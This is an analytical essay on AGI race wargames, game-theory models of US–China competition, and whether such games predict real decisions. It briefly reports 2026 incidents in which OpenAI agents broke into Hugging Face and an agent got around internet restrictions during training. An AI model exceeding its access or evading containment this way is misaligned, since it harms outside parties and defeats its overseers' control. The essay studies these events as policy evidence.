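Players of Intelligence Rising mostly raced, and no team held back RTAI because of an imminent safety concern. In the AI Futures Project's variants, a cautious United States persuaded China to agree to a pause, but a cautious China couldn't persuade the United States. Players of Two Moonshots divided between speeding up American AI and seeking an understanding with Beijing. In Cyber Surprise, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, and in Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted China's help once they knew that rogue agents were responsible. The Ottawa participants asked for emergency plans and treaties, although some hoped for an American winner. The European cabinets wanted independent experts and faster cooperation between countries, but they never had to decide whether to race. RAND offers Tsunami as a way to explore how states might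 behave, so it is more useful for suggesting ideas to test than for counting players' choices.

The exercises' results are most consistent on what makes people hurry. Players became more aggressive when they thought a rival was about to gain an irreversible advantage. This happened in games with and without a victory condition, so it probably isn't a product of one set of rules.

The exercises differ much more on cooperation, and their design could explain a good part of that, because a scripted China can't refuse an agreement or cheat on one. But the type of opponent doesn't fully determine the outcome. The AI Futures Project's game produced an American-led pause even with a live opponent, and players in Cyber Surprise didn't show restraint even though their opponent was scripted.

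Risk acceptance is even harder to compare, because only some players had a risk to accept. Teams in Intelligence Rising faced one when they deployed, but the players of Robot Insurgency started after the AI had escaped. The AI Futures Project's players make choices that can lead to disaster, but they don't know what goals the AI has drawn, so they can't tell how large a risk they are taking. A player who thinks the AI is probably aligned could approve the same training run as a player who doesn't care whether it is.

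Gruetzemacher and colleagues made AI in Intelligence Rising progress faster than their own median forecasts so that players would consider that it might come sooner than they expected. The faster pace also kept world politics familiar until the end of the game, but a shorter game leaves less time to build trust. They left out teams that had neither advanced AI research nor the power to regulate it, because such teams had been able to do little in the free-form years and had rarely changed the outcome. This is a reasonable ground for excluding them, but it also removes anyone who might have mediated between the two blocs.

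The same rules can lead players with different backgrounds to make different choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with a technical background focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A game for an AI company may therefore go differently from one for a university policy course.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tabulate twelve recurring patterns and list the rules connected with many of them. They connect deception with the rule that allows secret actions, and attacks by runners-up with the victory conditions. They list no rule for the finding that nationalisation is easier in China, although the facilitators demanded extra dice checks from American teams that tried it. A facilitator's repeated ruling can steer players as strongly as a written rule, and an outsider is less likely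 to notice it.

### Deploy or wait: an illustration

A more general version of the earlier deploy-or-wait example, again with invented numbers, shows how little a single decision to deploy can reveal. A team has built RTAI and a rival is close behind. The team values its own safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a safe win for the rival at *v*. If *v* = 0, the team considers the rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe, and if *v* = 1, it doesn't mind who wins.

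If the team deploys now, its system is safe with probability 0.6, so deploying is worth 0.6. Waiting a turn for more safety research would raise this to 0.9. But there is a 0.5 probability that the rival deploys first during that turn, with a system that is safe with probability 0.6. The value of waiting has two parts:

- The rival doesn't get there first, and the team deploys its improved system: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
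- The rival deploys first: 0.5 × 0.6 × *v* = 0.3*v*.

Waiting is therefore worth 0.45 + 0.3*v*. This is less than 0.6 whenever *v* is below 0.5, so a team that values a rival's safe win at less than half of its own will deploy and accept a 40% chance of catastrophe, even though waiting would reduce it to 25% (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4).

Such a team takes the extra 15 percentage points of risk only because it fears what the rival would do with a safe system. If the rival disappeared, the team would wait, because 0.9 is better than 0.6.

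A second player might value a rival's safe win at 80% of her own, which makes waiting worth 0.69, and still deploy. She may enjoy the gamble, believe that the chief executive she is playing would take it, or want to see how the game ends before she has to leave. Neither fear of the rival nor the payoffs explain her choice, but it looks the same as the first team's in the facilitator's notes.

In Intelligence Rising, the victory conditions give a team no credit for a rival's safe win. For someone who plays strictly to win, *v* is therefore 0 and waiting is worth 0.45. That player should deploy any system with more than a 45% chance of being safe, which can mean accepting a 54% chance that everyone loses. Someone who would never take that risk in real life could take it in the game by following the instructions. Some players surely also acted on their own values, so their *v* may have been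 higher, but nobody recorded it.

The threat from the rival also has to be large enough. With *v* at 0, waiting is worth 0.9 multiplied by the chance that the rival doesn't deploy first, which exceeds 0.6 if the rival's chance of being first is below one in three. A team with a comfortable lead should therefore wait even if it cares only about winning. The designers influence the rival's chance of being first when they decide how long a turn lasts and how easily a team can steal a rival's research. If a team could wait for three months instead of a whole two-year turn, the rival would have much less time to overtake it, but the team would also get less safety research done.

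### RAND's models of the race

Game theorists assign values to each side's possible outcomes and work out what each side should do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risks. They choose at the same time, and exactly one will build AGI.

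The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which includes whatever it gains from adopting its rival's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of added dangers such as misuse, a war or an AI that nobody controls.

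Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%. The expected payoffs for a small and a large shared cost are then:

| Shared cost | Both hold back | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 46 for the faster, 14 for the slower | 30 each |

At a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have gotten 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to hold back will probably fail, because each side gains by breaking it.

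At a cost of 30, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, scoring 60 instead of 46. Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. But mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium. The countries have to trust each other enough to reach the better one, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress ways to verify what a rival is doing.

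The general condition for the dilemma is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost *c*. In this example, it is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Racing is more attractive when the first-mover advantage is larger or the shared danger is smaller.

In the model, fear of catastrophe can't deter a country from racing once its rival has accelerated. Both countries lose *c* as soon as one accelerates, and the loss doesn't grow if the second does too. The second country therefore gains 16 by joining the race, whether *c* is 30 or 3,000. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racing countries created more danger than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration caused both to lose a further 20, that country would do better to hold back.

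#### When the race lasts many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, countries receive returns from ordinary AI progress. A country that cheats can gain in the round in which it cheats but then face a rival that accelerates for the rest of the race.

To continue the example with a cost of 10, suppose that each country earns 2 in every round before AGI if both hold back, and 1 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns 4 and its rival earns nothing. When AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, keeping an agreement to hold back is worth 68 in the long run. Breaking it is worth 59.6 if both countries accelerate permanently afterward, so both keep it. When the chance is 90%, keeping the agreement is worth about 60 and breaking it about 65. The countries have the same values in both cases, but at 90% a country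 that breaks the agreement will probably have AGI before its rival can punish it.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, both sides cheat in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who know that a session ends at five o'clock have some reason to cheat in the last turn, even if few of them would reason all the way back to the first.

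#### Sabotage as a mistake, a deterrent or an empty threat

Root's model of mutual sabotage also begins as a prisoner's dilemma. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs makes the rivalry less stable. Only his last extension, which adds accumulating risks, could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues include a shared danger in their payoffs from the start, so their results depend on how large it is.

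Repetition also has different effects in the two models, though both describe a race between the same two countries and start from a prisoner's dilemma. It increases instability in Root's model, but in the model by Abraham and colleagues it can support cooperation if AGI isn't too close and the interim returns from restraint are good enough. A designer trying to predict whether a longer game would make players more cooperative would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which model they used.

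Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think sabotage could keep the peace. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would respond to an aggressive bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it. They hope this threat would deter such bids, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

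A facilitator has to take a side in this dispute whenever a team attacks a data centre. If the attack succeeds on a four or higher on a six-sided die, sabotage works half the time, and leading teams have good reason to fear it. If it succeeds only on a six, they can mostly ignore the threat. Players may then conclude that sabotage does or doesn't deter a race, when the result mainly reflects how vulnerable the facilitator thinks data centres are.

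### Why built-in payoffs can't confirm themselves

Suppose a designer turns the first row of the payoff table into a scoring sheet and gives it to 40 pairs of players, and both players accelerate in 36 of the pairs. She can conclude that most players understood the scores and followed them. But the result is no evidence that the United States and China face those payoffs, because she chose the numbers. If she had used the second row, many pairs might have held back, and that would not have been evidence that great powers can cooperate either.

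Intelligence Rising has no scoring sheet of this kind, but its victory conditions and safety rolls steer players in some of the same ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly zero sum" and say duplicity is to be expected as a result. Strictly, the game isn't zero-sum, because everyone can lose together and the teams share an interest in avoiding that. But if the world survives, one side can win only if the other loses. Players' deception under these rules therefore adds little evidence that the real race is zero-sum.

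Such a game can still produce evidence about how people behave. When the shared loss is 30, both restraint and racing are equilibria, so theory alone can't be used to predict what two countries will do. A designer could find out which equilibrium players usually reach, and whether a few minutes of private talks or an inspection changes that. It would also be informative if many pairs held back when the loss is 10, since each player could score higher by racing.

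Players sometimes resist the designers' assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players often objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to take control of everything. The facilitators aren't sure whether these players understood markets well or just struggled to imagine something so unfamiliar. Either way, the objection is evidence of the players' own beliefs, because the rules didn't prompt it. At one player's request, the designers added a rule for computing power because it had become important in play. In games with that rule, a fight over chips is weaker evidence that players would have fought over them without it.

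The Day After games avoid much of this circularity because nobody gives the players payoffs. When a player in Two Moonshots recommends an aggressive programme because she thinks second place would be permanent, she reveals her estimate of *A* − *B*. This is useful to know about someone who advises governments, but it doesn't measure the first-mover advantage. Even if ten officials share an estimate, they may all have taken it from the same briefing.

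### Changing one rule at a time

An organiser could learn much more by repeatedly running the same late-game position in two versions that differ in only one way. The groups should be made up of similar people, and a coin toss should decide which version each group plays. Otherwise the AI companies might all play one version and the student societies the other.

The most direct test would vary the score a team gets if its rival wins safely. Every team would get the odds from the illustration, but half would score 0 for that outcome and half would score 0.8. Teams that try to maximize their score should deploy in the first version, where waiting is worth 0.45, and wait in the second, where it is worth 0.69. If nearly all teams deploy in both versions, the victory condition wasn't the main reason they deployed. They might distrust the rival's safety work, be playing reckless characters, or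 want to finish the game.

The facilitator could tell these apart by asking each player to write down four things before the team decides: the chance that the system is safe, the chance that the rival deploys first, how good a safe win for the rival would be, and whether the player is recommending a choice or predicting what a real leader would do. If a team deploys and its answers favour deploying, the choice is consistent with its fears. If its answers favour waiting, something other than those fears influenced the choice, and the debrief can concentrate on that. Writing answers might make players more careful than usual, so some groups should play without the questions.

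Other changes would test other parts of the design:

- **A live China.** Half of the groups in Two Moonshots would face a team that can reject an agreement or speed up in response, and the others would play against the usual script. If support for an understanding with China falls in the first half, the script had made that advice too easy.
- **A hidden ending.** Some groups would know which turn is the last, while for others a die would decide after each turn whether play continues. More cheating in the first set would suggest that players were exploiting the end of the session.
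- **A routine question about cheating.** In half of the games of Intelligence Rising, players who wanted to break a treaty would have to write a secret order of their own, without the facilitator asking whether they were complying. If defection then became rare, the question had been prompting it.
- **A different facilitator.** Several facilitators would rule on the same written actions without seeing each other's rulings. Wide disagreement would mean that some outcomes depend more on who runs the game than on who plays it.

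These tests need more runs than most organisers have made of any one scenario. If nine of ten groups deployed under one rule and three of ten under the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in fifty tries. If the results were five of six and two of six, chance would produce such a gap about once in four tries. RAND's first 52 runs, which Girven described as part of a growing empirical base, covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six runs each. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario between its four runs. Adding players to each room wouldn't help much, because people who have argued for two hours and then given joint advice count as one group.

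Online play would make repetition cheaper, but it may change the behaviour organisers want to measure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players had more creative ideas when they could argue with teammates in the same room, and that facilitators lost track of events more easily when teams held many video calls and sent private messages. They don't think these differences changed the stories that emerged. An organiser could check by varying the setting too, and should at least avoid playing one version of a rule online and the other in person.

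## Whether choices in a game predict what real leaders do

A perfectly controlled experiment with these games would show why players choose as they do, but not whether a real president or chief executive would choose the same way. That depends on external validity, the degree to which behaviour in a game matches behaviour in the real situation. Nobody can check this directly for AGI, because no leader has yet had to decide whether to use a system that might dominate the world or destroy it. Research on other wargames, most of it about nuclear war, offers an indirect check, as does the conduct of governments and AI companies in 2026.

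### What other wargames suggest

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues expect wargames to resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do. They give four reasons, which Tecott sets out in her review: players are more immersed, elite players are closer to real decision-makers than the usual survey sample, players decide together as leaders and advisers do, and players face the consequences of their decisions.

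Few AGI exercises have all four advantages. Intelligence Rising has had few senior players, and in RAND's scripted games the players' advice changes nothing.

Tecott accepts that a wargame may be more realistic than a survey, but doubts that it is realistic enough. She thinks it is a leap to assume that players behave as policymakers would under the stress of facing destroyed cities and millions of deaths. A result might also hold only for the crisis in the scenario. Yet she thinks Lin-Greenberg and colleagues are too cautious when they advise designers against prediction. Someone who runs a well-designed game many times could reasonably revise their estimate of how likely a behaviour is, even if no single game can forecast a war.

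#### Officials who held back

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. They decided against nuclear attacks partly to avoid retaliation, but also because they feared for their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

Real leaders have held back too. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that the answer to the question in Pauly's title, whether U.S. leaders would push the button, has historically been an almost unqualified no. This is a rare case in which choices in the games can be compared with real ones, and they agree. The agreement is only modest evidence, because few real crises have gone as far as the games did and Pauly could study only records that officials had chosen to declassify.

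The players' reasons for nuclear restraint also apply poorly to AGI. A nuclear attack invites retaliation, but a working AGI might leave the rival unable to retaliate. The first country to use nuclear weapons again would probably be condemned, whereas a company that releases the most capable AI so far usually wins customers. AGI may also have no substitute, while conventional weapons can often do a nuclear weapon's job. Officials who would never launch a nuclear missile might therefore approve an AI system with a similar chance of killing millions.

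#### A new weapon and too much confidence

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the kind of controlled comparison that AGI exercises still lack. They had 580 players in 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in one of the state's regions.

Every team learned from two handouts whether it had a cyber exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against it. Each team got one of the four possible combinations at random. It then wrote a response plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and another for a second crisis, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Teams played without a live opponent or adjudication, so their situations differed only in the handouts.

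The players were more experienced than those in most AGI exercises. More than half called themselves senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and only 18% were students or at entry level.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 85% ordered air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons. One player, acting as head of government, reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use them.

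Every team that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. The rate of use was 21% among teams that had the exploit and no weakness of their own, and 11% among teams that had both. These percentages represent about ten teams at most, so they could easily have been somewhat higher or lower. But roughly half of all teams had no exploit, so all the nuclear users would very rarely have had it by chance.

In Schneider and colleagues' game, the exploit was more dangerous than the weakness in nuclear command systems. Most scholarship, they write, treats such weaknesses as the most dangerous result of digital technology. The two handouts described the exploit and the weakness in nearly the same uncertain terms, but players trusted the exploit more than the wording justified. In the second crisis, over 80% of the teams with the exploit used it, and about 30% of the teams without it wrote it into their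 plans anyway. The weakness mostly made players more careful, although some teams responded by giving junior commanders, or machines, the authority to launch.

The overconfidence probably carries over to AGI better than the nuclear restraint. A company that has just built RTAI also has a new capability that may or may not work as hoped. Suppose, as in the earlier deploy-or-wait illustration, the system has a 60% chance of being safe and the company values a rival's safe win at 80% of its own. Waiting is then worth 0.69, more than deploying, so the company should wait. But if its chief executive overestimates the chance of safety at 80%, deploying looks better, even if he isn't reckless and doesn't hate his rival.

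The handout also said it was unclear how long the exploit would last. Players of Cyber Surprise were in a similar position when they made their "use it or lose it" argument. Schneider and colleagues' game was not about AGI and had different designers, so it provides independent support for the idea that a new but possibly temporary advantage makes people more aggressive. The match is loose, though, because the designers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, and teams never saw what their plans achieved.

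A larger project on deterrence suggests how organisers could measure such effects for AGI. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the project ran 394 games with 1,090 players and recorded what players would have done without a threat as well as what they did after one. A team in an AGI game could write down whether it would start a dangerous training run, then decide again after a rival threatened to sabotage its data centres. Comparing the two decisions would show how far the threat deterred the team.

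#### Do students choose like officials?

In *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, Pauly studied officials rather than the public because the public doesn't make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The same objection applies to games in which students play presidents.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer found in 2022 that elites and the public are more alike than this suggests. He collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. In each experiment, the researchers changed something, such as a detail of a scenario, and measured how far people's answers shifted. The difference between the two groups' shifts was statistically significant in 24% of Kertzer's 162 comparisons, and in 12% after he corrected for the number of tests.

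He also compared the foreign policy attitudes of 5,741 American leaders and 20,479 members of the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the apparent gap between leaders and citizens therefore came from demographic differences rather than from being a leader.

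Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the similarity in attitudes but were less sure about the experiments. They removed 23 comparisons they thought didn't belong, such as placebo tests, and pooled similar ones. This raised the share of comparisons with a significant difference to 23%, using the same correction.

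A more serious problem is that most of the experiments had little effect on either group. Only 28 of the changes had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. If a new detail in a scenario moves neither group, the groups look alike, but we don't learn whether they would react alike to a detail that mattered. The public reacted differently from elites to 19 of the 30 changes that moved elites. This probably exaggerates the gap, since selecting cases with a strong elite reaction also tends to select cases where elites differ from everyone else.

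This research gives some reason not to dismiss AGI exercises played by students. Age, education and nationality may explain more of the difference between a student's choices and a minister's than the minister's job does, and organisers could partly correct for that by recruiting a wider range of people. But the research concerns individuals answering questions, whereas a president has secret intelligence, a staff, a party and legal responsibility for what happens.

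Kertzer's elites were mostly people in politics and government, so the findings about them may not apply to heads of AI companies. These executives have usually already decided that building very powerful AI is worth the risk, and a student playing one may not have. This could make real executives readier to deploy than the players are. But they also know more about their own systems and would be held responsible for a disaster, which could make them more cautious. Neither the nuclear games nor the surveys can show which effect is larger.

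### Why language models can't stand in for officials

Presidents and chief executives are hard to recruit as players. Language models are always available and can play thousands of games, which makes them tempting substitutes.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a tournament of 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a simulated accident made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

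At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. By comparison, only 9% of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' second crisis used nuclear weapons.

The contrast is striking, but the two games had different rules. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalates further generally gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game. Schneider and colleagues' teams had no score to improve. As in the AGI exercises, the rules may explain a good deal of the behaviour, and people might also have used nuclear weapons more often under Payne's rules. Since only models played in Payne's tournament, its results can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of using models as players.

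*Human vs. machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models more directly with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. This would be a serious fault in an AGI game, where the American players should respond differently to a cautious Chinese leader than to a reckless one.

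An organiser would also have to decide which model to use, and that choice could determine whether the simulated leaders stay calm or escalate. In one of Payne's scenarios, about the credibility of an alliance, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and the game ended after 16 turns.

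An organiser also can't assume that a model that was cautious in one setting will be cautious in another. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, largely because it held back while they escalated. In games with a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won six of eight. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in sixteen. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't be certain that time pressure caused the change.

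Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war. In both, the model had chosen a slightly less extreme action, which a simulated accident then escalated. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Running more games with an AI model wouldn't correct for differences between its choices and those of real officials. If officials would hold back an unsafe AI in 30% of cases and the model would do so in 5%, 10,000 runs with the model would produce a very precise estimate of 5%. Payne thinks AI simulations could be a powerful tool once researchers know where models do and don't reason like people. To find that out for AGI, researchers would first need many games with officials, which they don't have. They would then have to repeat some of the work for each new model.

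This limits what the AI Futures Project could learn from its planned online game, and what CSIS can learn about Beijing from its AI opponent. Models are better suited to finding loopholes in the rules before people play. They also belong in the games as advisers. Payne expects governments to use AI increasingly in urgent strategic decisions, for example to assess whether a crisis is escalating. A game in which officials make decisions with advice from a language model might therefore be more realistic than one played by officials or models alone.

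### The games and the events of 2026

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising ended in July 2024, so the facilitators couldn't have fitted their findings to the events of 2026. But AGI exercises have produced so many patterns that some will match almost any news, which makes a match weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies behave as they do in the games. If an event is 60% likely when that is true and 40% likely when it isn't, seeing it should raise their estimate only to 60%.

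#### A promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported the change. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This fits the games well, since players of Intelligence Rising argued for safety but didn't want to be the only ones to slow down. Anthropic's condition about a significant lead also matches the deploy-or-wait illustration, although no facilitator prompted the company and it had no victory conditions to meet.

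Still, Anthropic changed a rule about what it might do later. It didn't release a system it believed to be unsafe. The new policy therefore shows how the company intends to weigh safety against competition, but not what risk it would accept.

#### Pauses after an accident

OpenAI's conduct looks very different. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

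On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI halted "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

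OpenAI's two-week pause in August doesn't refute the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising delayed RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. A team that waits in the game gives up a two-year turn, and two weeks is about 2% of that. If a player had done what OpenAI did, the facilitator's notes would probably have recorded no delay, so the game provides little evidence about pauses of a few weeks.

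Holding back one product is also much easier than giving up decisive AI. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and could fix GPT-6.1 Astra and release it later, while a team that holds back RTAI in the game may never get another chance. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.1 Astra would have given OpenAI a lasting lead over its rivals, let alone power over governments.

A company can also use a model it doesn't sell. In October, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* described how much work such a model can do. If AI that automates research wins the race, a company could withhold its best system from the public and still race with it. To forgo decisive AI, it would have to stop using the system internally too.

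By this standard, the pause in September is stronger evidence of restraint than the shelved release, because it covered training and much of the models' use as well as sales. OpenAI also had close rivals. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The pause is evidence against a player's belief that AI companies never slow down alone.

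OpenAI's pause fits two other patterns from the games better. Players of Intelligence Rising found it easier to pause before anyone had RTAI than to wait once they had it, although those pauses usually involved an agreement with other teams. Players of Robot Insurgency changed their priorities quickly once AI agents had visibly escaped. OpenAI likewise slowed down after its agents did something outsiders could see.

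The company may have paused for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reported one investigation in September, and Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reported another. A company whose software attacks other businesses has to think about courts, customers and insurers, and no player in Intelligence Rising represents them. If these pressures caused the pauses, the game leaves out an important reason why real companies might be more careful than players.

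#### Washington and Beijing

President Trump's position resembles that of the racing governments in the games. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* reported his promise on 29 September. A few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. An American president who sees little danger and whose country is ahead has little reason to give anything up for a pause, a problem China also faced in the AI Futures Project's Optimal China game.

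The companies' behaviour that month only partly fits the games. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow frontier AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Players running companies in Intelligence Rising also urged caution while they kept building. But Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Players rarely prioritised such checks, so the companies have at least promised more than most players did.

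On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel resembles the back channel to Beijing that players of Robot Insurgency wanted. The two governments have started setting one up after some alarming incidents but before a catastrophe.

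A channel for talking about accidents doesn't limit what either country builds. Events in 2026 so far are therefore consistent with the games' finding that rivals seldom agree to slow down. This is weak support, because agreements between great powers take years and most theories would have predicted none by now.

Secret cheating on an agreement to slow down remains untested because the two countries have no such agreement. A guarantee that the losers could go on governing themselves is also untested. Attacks on the leading country's AI projects are harder to judge, because a government that sabotaged a rival's data centre would try to make it look like an accident, and the victim might have its own reasons to keep quiet. A lack of news reports would therefore be weak evidence that no attacks had happened.

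The decision to deploy RTAI is untested too, and a clear test may come only when it is too late to learn from it. Organisers could test less dramatic predictions much sooner. Before the next exchange in the US–China dialogue, due by November, they could write down how likely they think the two countries are to agree to share incident reports, inspect each other's safety work or limit any kind of training. Experts who have never run a game could do the same. If the organisers' forecasts were better over several such events, that would be some evidence that watching people play teaches something about what governments do.

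## Whether taking part changes views and policy

A game that is a poor predictor of what leaders would do might still change how they think, and many organisers hope it will. A deputy minister who spends an afternoon playing the race could change in four ways. She might find AGI more plausible, for example by raising her estimate of the chance that it arrives within ten years from 10% to 40%. She might also become more afraid of a catastrophe, come to prefer a different policy, such as licences for large training runs, or act differently in office, for instance by ordering a contingency plan.

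None of these changes guarantees another. Someone who comes to believe that AGI is close may want her country to hurry, as some players of RAND's Two Moonshots did. An official may also finish a game in favour of pausing AGI development and then do nothing about it, because her minister disagrees or the government has already spent the money. Even with good evidence that a game frightened its players, we would know little about whether it made any policy more careful.

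### What players and facilitators report

The designers of Intelligence Rising want the game to change beliefs. One of the three aims CSER lists is to make RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies and to students of AI governance. The others are to teach these people lessons from AI governance research and to study how they think about the subject. To evaluate the game, the organisers survey participants before and after play, observe the session and ask the facilitator for an assessment.

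Before-and-after surveys from dozens of games would be very useful, but the results don't seem to be public. CSER promised publications "shortly", and in 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced an evaluation by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming. As of October 2026, that evaluation doesn't seem to have been published, so outsiders know the general method but not the sample size or results.

The remaining evidence is facilitators' impressions of how players' beliefs changed. A facilitator usually sees a group for about four hours and seldom learns what the players think a month later. A player who says in the debrief that the game terrified her may have changed her mind, or she may be saying what she thinks the facilitator wants to hear.

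A few players have described how a game affected them. Steven Adler wrote in the title of his account that playing the AI had changed how he thinks about AI risk, although as a former OpenAI researcher he almost certainly knew the subject already. The American player who was shaken by his own support for Alphabet's attempt at AGI learned something about his behaviour, which may be more valuable than a new estimate of the risk. But people who found a game unconvincing have less reason to write about it, so these accounts probably overstate the usual effect.

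The facilitators also became more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese lead if a treaty guaranteed other states their autonomy. The second change is a shift in policy preference. But they had watched games for about four years, which is very different from playing once. During those years Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States restricted chip exports to China, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, and any of these could have changed their minds about war or AI. Some of what they learned may also have come from assumptions they had built into the rules themselves.

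### A survey at Harvard

The closest comparison with quantitative results is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of people who attended a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the book with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

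Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89.

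The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't move at all: 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Newcomers moved the most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
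| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

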